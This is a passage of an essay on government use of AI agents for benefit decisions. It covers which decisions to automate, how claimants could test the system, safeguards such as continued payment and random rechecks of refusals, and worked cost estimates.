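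Some people would still prefer the second result, because taxpayers can absorb a loss that might force one person out of her home. *Addington* rests on similar reasoning. But the argument is weaker for benefits than for locking someone up, since wrongful payments use money the agency could have spent on people who qualify.

Proving that software works also takes time. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring such proof in every case involving computer output. The Ministry of Justice points out that computer evidence is common in high-volume prosecutions such as driving offences. Thimbleby notes in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that the presumption speeds up trials by avoiding technical arguments. Sales expects courts examining automated decisions to need more expert evidence, which will be slow and expensive. In a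 benefit system, other claimants would have to wait while the experts argued.

Chakrabarti's second amendment would have avoided much of this problem by requiring prosecutors to prove reliability only when someone had reasonable grounds to challenge it. Other countries already demand more than England does. Arbuthnot told the Lords that, according to the minister, French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and German courts accept a system's output only if it has passed formal tests. He added that criminal justice there had not come to a halt.

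Even the amended rule would have left a gap in defendants' access to evidence. Baroness Kidron, who supported the amendment, asked how people could make their case without proper access to the system that had produced the evidence. If a court examines software only after a reasonable challenge, a defendant needs to see the error records before she can make one. An institution could hand over those records quickly if it had already organised them. Otherwise, it would cause much of the delay itself.

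## Which decisions to hand to AI agents, and on what terms

Courts and tribunals deal with a mistake after it has hurt somebody. An institution can do more beforehand, when it chooses which decisions to give to an AI agent and who bears the loss if the agent is wrong. Many institutions are making these choices now. *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that more than half of US federal agencies plan to try AI agents, but fewer than a third have a framework for overseeing them.

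Some governments use AI agents for work that doesn't involve refusing anyone anything. Virginia used them to read its regulatory documents, and PYMNTS reports that the state cut permit processing time by nearly 80 percent. Kansas has gone further. Its labour department replaced a 1970s computer system, and machines now decide some cases while staff handle those that need judgment, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). A claimant would most need to know whether the machines can refuse a claim or only approve one, but the article leaves this open.

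### Comparing an agent with the officials it would replace

Supporters of automation want each agency to compare software with its officials, one task at a time. Penn Carey Law's *ALGORITHM vs. ALGORITHM*, a summary of Coglianese and Lai's article, describes three ways to do this. An agency could apply the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*. It could express every benefit and cost in money and automate if that improves the total. Or it could judge officials and software against a checklist of criteria, which Coglianese and Lai think is the most practical.

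The choice of method can affect the decision. Suppose an agent would save $2 million a year in staff time but wrongly refuse 100 more people, who would lose $5,000 each. Counted in money, the net gain is $1.5 million. A checklist shows the 100 people separately, so the agency has to decide whether the savings justify wrongly refusing them. But a checklist doesn't fix how much each criterion counts, so an agency determined to cut staff can still give savings the most weight.

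Coglianese and Lai would include effects on the wider public in the checklist, but they ask only that the software do better than the present system. If people now wait hours on the phone, an imperfect chatbot could still be a great improvement. By that standard, an agency would probably adopt an AI system that cut wrongful refusals from 10 to 7 percent, even if the people it wrongly refused were much less likely to get a remedy. To avoid overlooking these people, the agency would have to include the chance of a remedy in its checklist.

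They also recommend running the software alongside officials for a trial period, publishing the test results, and continuing to test it after it takes over, while the agency still has the staff who used to do the work. *The Automated Administrative State* argues that agencies owe their authority to expertise and flexibility, and that they give up both when they automate. An agency that dismisses its experienced officials also loses the people who could tell whether a refusal was right.

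### Approval before use

Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm before they use it. He would forbid some uses however accurate the algorithm was, and his main example is police facial recognition. For other uses, the agency would ask how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy tests show the algorithm to be, given the stakes. It could rely mainly on a trustworthy algorithm for decisions that need little discretion. People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people should normally decide, and use the algorithm only if rigorous research shows that it improves their decisions.

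Some decisions in a disability claim take almost no discretion, such as checking whether the claimant has paid enough contributions, while others take a lot, such as judging whether he had a good reason for missing a medical examination. An agency could have an AI agent check the contributions and leave the judgment about the missed examination to officials.

Green would also have the agency test how people work with the algorithm, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. Solove and Matsumi give a reason for such tests. They argue that human and machine decision-making are not readily compatible, which suggests that a good agent and a good official may work poorly together.

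Green's model for public approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments can use surveillance technology only after a public meeting and the council's approval. A federal agency could publish its plan and answer comments, as it does when it makes a rule.

This would be awkward for AI agents, because engineers change them so often. The roofer's agency could not have repaired its agent in an afternoon if every new instruction needed a vote. But if changes never needed a vote, the agency could win approval for one agent and end up using a very different one. A sensible compromise would be to approve the agent along with a maximum error rate and the tests that measure it, and to require a new vote before the agency raises that maximum or gives the agent new kinds of decisions.

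Public approval also does little to protect unpopular groups. Robodebt was the policy of an elected government, and voters might well have approved a plan to recover overpaid benefits if nobody had explained income averaging to them.

### Letting people rerun their own case

Critics who worry about appeals want to give the affected person some of the institution's tools. In *Beyond Explanation*, the independent researcher Matthew Stewart proposes giving anyone harmed by an automated decision 30 days to request access to a test copy of the system. The person could change facts in her own case and see whether the result changed. The test copy would have to be the version that made the decision, and missing records would count against the institution.

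Stewart imagines that a hiring program rejects Maria, a 58-year-old woman, because she scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This doesn't guarantee her the job, but it gives her grounds for an appeal, and the employer must explain why the year mattered so much. She didn't need to see the program's code to learn this, so the employer can't refuse on the grounds of trade secrecy.

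The roofer could have used this right to give the September letter a new reference number, but he had no reason to suspect the number. Stewart partly solves this problem with a standard set of 10 to 15 tests that the institution would run on request, using changes that regulators have decided shouldn't matter. For a benefit agent, these changes could include renumbering and reordering the documents. The roofer would only have to ask for the tests and read a plain-language report.

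Each person could run up to 50 tests, a limit meant to stop people from mapping out how the system works. That is plenty for a formula but not for an agent whose answers vary. A claimant who ran the original file and a changed file ten times each would use 20 tests on one question, so she could ask only two questions. A higher limit would help her, but it would also make it easier for dishonest people to find wording that gets a claim approved.

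Institutions could cheat as well, by making the test copy behave better than the real system. Stewart wants regulators to run surprise tests and punish institutions for any difference. He expects the whole arrangement to cost less than a tenth of what an institution spends deploying the system. He bases this partly on American credit-report disputes, which cost $5 to $10 each. An agent that reads 600 pages on every run would probably cost more.

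Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over algorithms. People who obtained some evidence about how the system had behaved won 101 of their 109 concluded disputes, while those who obtained none won 1 of 11. He warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, since lawyers turn down cases they can't prove and strong cases are more likely to get access to evidence. The figures therefore don't show that a right to run tests would help many more people win. But Citron's point about experts also applies to these tests, because if one claimant's test exposes a fault, the agency can correct it for everyone.

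### Which decisions suit an agent

The evidence from benefit offices and insurers suggests three questions to ask before automating any decision. Can the institution undo the harm if the agent is wrong? Would it notice a wrongful refusal? Could the affected person contest one? The typical answers vary widely between decisions.

| Decision | Can the institution undo the harm? | Would it notice a wrongful refusal? | Could the person contest it? |
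|---|---|---|---|
| Booking an appointment | Usually | Often, because people ring up | Easily |
| A company's building permit | Mostly, with money | Often, because the company complains | Usually, with a lawyer |
| A new disability claim | Only partly | Rarely | With difficulty |
| Stopping a benefit over suspected fraud | Only partly | Rarely | With difficulty, and often too late |
| Deporting someone | Often not | Rarely | Hardly at all from abroad |

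Whether the harm can be undone matters most, because noticing a mistake or winning an appeal helps much less once the damage is permanent. Some British students had already lost their university places by the time the government raised their exam grades. An agency could let an agent book appointments and handle simple permits with light supervision. But an official should make the decision before anyone is deported, with the original file and enough time to review it properly.

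An institution can also make disability claims safer to automate. If it pays for independent advisers, more claimants can contest a refusal, and if it checks a random sample of refusals, it will notice more of its mistakes. But a claimant who can't heat her home still can't wait long for a correction.

### Automatic awards and automatic refusals

An agency can avoid much of the problem by letting an agent approve claims but not refuse them. The agent would pay every claim that clearly qualified and send the rest to officials. When the agent made a mistake, the agency would usually lose money it could afford to lose, and nobody would have to appeal. Britain's EU Settlement Scheme worked roughly like this.

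Suppose an agency decides 200,000 new claims and renewals a year, and each decision takes $150 of officials' time. If an AI agent approves 120,000 of them, the agency saves $18 million. Suppose 2 percent of these approvals are wrong, compared with 1.5 percent if officials had made them. The agency then pays 600 more people who don't qualify. If the benefit is worth $12,000 a year, the extra payments cost $7.2 million a year, which leaves the agency $10.8 million better off.

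Claimants are protected from an AI agent's overpayments only if the agency doesn't later demand the money back. Otherwise, a woman who answered every question honestly and spent the payments on rent would be in debt because of the agent's mistake. The agency should write off overpayments that the AI agent caused, unless the claimant gave misleading information.

People whose claims the agent doesn't approve can also suffer. An official may treat the lack of automatic approval as a bad sign, and if the agency has cut too many staff, a claim can wait a year without anyone refusing it. The agency should use some of its savings to give officials more time for the harder files. It should also hide the agent's reasons for not approving a claim until the official has reached their own view.

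Some agencies also have reasons to avoid automatic awards. American states, for example, may soon face large bills for overpaying food assistance. In other fields, a wrong approval can harm third parties, as in Coglianese and Lai's example of an AI system that decides who gets a commercial pilot's licence. An agency using such a system should worry at least as much about approvals as about refusals.

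### Making the institution carry the loss

An agency that automates refusals can still agree to bear more of the burden of its mistakes. The failures of MiDAS, Robodebt and WISeR suggest several terms for doing this, and the law already requires some of them in some jurisdictions.

Before it stops a payment, claims a debt or alleges fraud, the agency should have evidence that would persuade someone who hadn't seen the software's result, such as the information Australian officers used to request from employers before Robodebt. An agency can't be expected to disprove every new claim, but it could tell the claimant which condition he seems to fail and which documents it relied on, and give him two weeks to reply. The roofer would have pointed out the September letter. If an official spends an hour, at $50, on each of 70,000 benefits refused or stopped in a year, the annual cost is $3.5 million.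 These safeguards won't work if officials simply confirm what the agent proposes, or if the agency treats silence as an admission, as Michigan did.

When someone appeals the loss of a benefit, the agency should keep paying until the appeal is over. This extends the rule in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that a hearing must come before welfare payments stop. Suppose 5,000 people appeal, each receives $1,000 a month, each appeal takes four months, and half of them fail. The agency pays $10 million it didn't owe, much of which it may never recover. But it saves $2.5 million for each month it cuts from the wait, which gives it a good reason to decide appeals faster.

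Continued payment also encourages people to file weak appeals, which chatbots have made easy to write. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* identifies complex, high-value services as the most exposed to surges in the near term, and disability benefits fit that description. Continued payment does not help new applicants such as the roofer, who have no payments to continue.

After the agency repairs a fault, it should look for everyone the fault may have harmed. The DWP has shown that a department can review hundreds of thousands of old decisions. A legislature could make such reviews compulsory instead of leaving them to a minister or a court. Most of the cost would be arrears that the agency already owed. A duty to review would give the agency another reason not to look for faults, so somebody outside it needs the power to order checks.

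The agency should publish how many people it refused, how many appealed, how long they waited, and how many got the decision changed, including those who won before a ruling. Publication costs little if the agency already keeps the figures. Managers could still make the figures look better by discouraging appeals, so a sudden fall in appeals should raise as much suspicion as a rise in reversals.

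Finally, the agency shouldn't pay its software supplier more for refusing people, as Medicare does in WISeR. It could pay a fixed sum for each case and deduct money for any wrongful refusals or awards found in random checks. A supplier on a fixed fee may make less effort to catch people who don't qualify, so the checks have to cover awards too. The supplier may also guess that the agency will renew the contract only if spending falls. Coglianese and Lai propose that contracts guarantee the agency access to information about the algorithm, its data and its test results, and the right to disclose it. Without that access, the agency could hardly tell whether the supplier was refusing too many people.

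### Rechecking refusals that nobody appealed

These terms mostly help people who appeal or who suffer from a fault the agency already knows about. To find other people harmed by errors, the agency has to recheck a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, much as the US health department's inspector general sampled insurers' refusals. *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence* (Haim, 2024) argues that courts review decisions only sporadically and concentrate on individual errors, while agencies' own quality controls have often done more to improve accuracy, which is a reason to make such checks routine.

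Haim also lists misaligned incentives among the obstacles to internal controls, and the Board of Veterans' Appeals showed how a quality team can produce a flattering number. An outside auditor should therefore choose the files and set the standard. The people who recheck the files should decide each case before seeing the agent's answer, and call the claimant if the file leaves something unclear.

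Suppose 60,000 of the agency's 70,000 refusals went unappealed. Experienced officials recheck 400 of them at random, at a cost of $20,000, and find that 32 were wrong, or 8 percent. The usual formula for the margin of error gives a 95 percent interval of

0.08 ± 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 400)

or about 5.3 to 10.7 percent. Among all 60,000 refusals, the best estimate is therefore 4,800 wrongful ones, and the likely range is 3,200 to 6,400. The agency's appeal figures would never have revealed these people.

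The sample shows roughly how many people the agency owes but identifies only 32 of them. To find the rest, the agency should check what went wrong in those 32 cases. Suppose its records show that the agent skipped a letter as a duplicate in 40 of the 400 sampled files, and that 20 of those 40 refusals were wrong. The other 12 mistakes have no common cause. The records also show that the agent skipped a letter as a duplicate in 6,000 of the 60,000 files.

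| Files | Number | Expected wrongful refusals | Cost of rechecking | Cost per person found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent skipped a letter | 6,000 | 3,000 | $300,000 | $100 |
| All others | 54,000 | 1,800 | $2.7 million | $1,500 |

The agency should recheck the 6,000 files first, then continue to the larger group. If each wrongly refused person has gone nine months without $1,000 a month, the agency owes that person $9,000, six times what it costs to find one such person in the larger group. On this comparison, rechecking is worthwhile as long as at least about 1 file in 180 contains a wrongful refusal. Rechecking everything would take 60,000 hours, or about 38 officials working for a year. Writing to people and asking them to apply again would be much cheaper, but very few people asked for a review when the DWP wrote to them.

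The agency also has to decide whether to keep using the agent in the meantime. It should have set a limit on the agent's error rate before starting, perhaps based on a similar check of its officials. If 3 percent of the officials' unappealed refusals were wrong, the agent's 8 percent is clearly worse, since even the bottom of its range is above 5 percent. The agency should stop automatic refusals that day, though it can let the agent keep approving claims. If the officials' rate were 9 percent, going back to them wouldn't help, but the agency would still owe money to the 4,800 people.

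Engineers can then repair the agent and test it on 400 new files that it would refuse, before any letters go out. If no more than 5 of those refusals are wrong, the agency can be reasonably confident that the true error rate among refusals is below 3 percent and let the agent refuse claims again. The agency should act without waiting for a sample if a single appeal exposes a fault that is probably still harming people.

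Shutting down an AI agent requires a plan and enough staff to take over its work. According to PYMNTS, fewer than a third of federal agencies have a documented procedure for doing so. An agency that has dismissed most of its officials may keep a faulty agent running because it can't make decisions without it.

### Whether the safeguards use up the savings

One objection is that agencies automate because they can't afford enough officials, and these terms would require them to hire officials again. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after staff cuts (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would give agents as few powers as possible and monitor them continuously. Rojas was talking about government IT in general, not benefit claims, but benefit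 offices have lost staff too.

In the example, the safeguards are expensive but cost less than automation saves. If the agent decides all 200,000 cases, the agency saves $30 million a year in officials' time. Checking the evidence before each refusal costs $3.5 million, continued payment $10 million, rechecking all 60,000 files $3 million, and four random samples a year $80,000. The total is about $16.6 million, which leaves $13.4 million of the savings.

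Continued payment makes up most of the cost. Where the law already requires continued payment, automation doesn't add that cost, and the agency keeps $23.4 million. Otherwise, the agency would do better to let the agent handle only awards, which would save $18 million and require few of these safeguards. These figures are invented. An agency that handles only a few thousand claims might find that the safeguards cost more than automation saves. In that case it shouldn't automate refusals, but it could still use an agent to sort documents or approve simple claims.

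The agency owes the 4,800 people about $43 million in arrears, more than the agent saves in a year. But the law entitled them to that money from the start, so paying it doesn't reduce any real saving. If automation looks affordable only because the agency never pays these people, they are bearing its cost.

The objection is stronger when the alternative is a long queue. If claimants now wait a year for an official and an agent could answer in a week, insisting on every safeguard first would leave people who qualify without money for longer. The agency can get most of the benefit by letting the agent approve claims straight away, since a quick refusal often doesn't help the claimant. It can add automatic refusals later, once it has the staff to check them.
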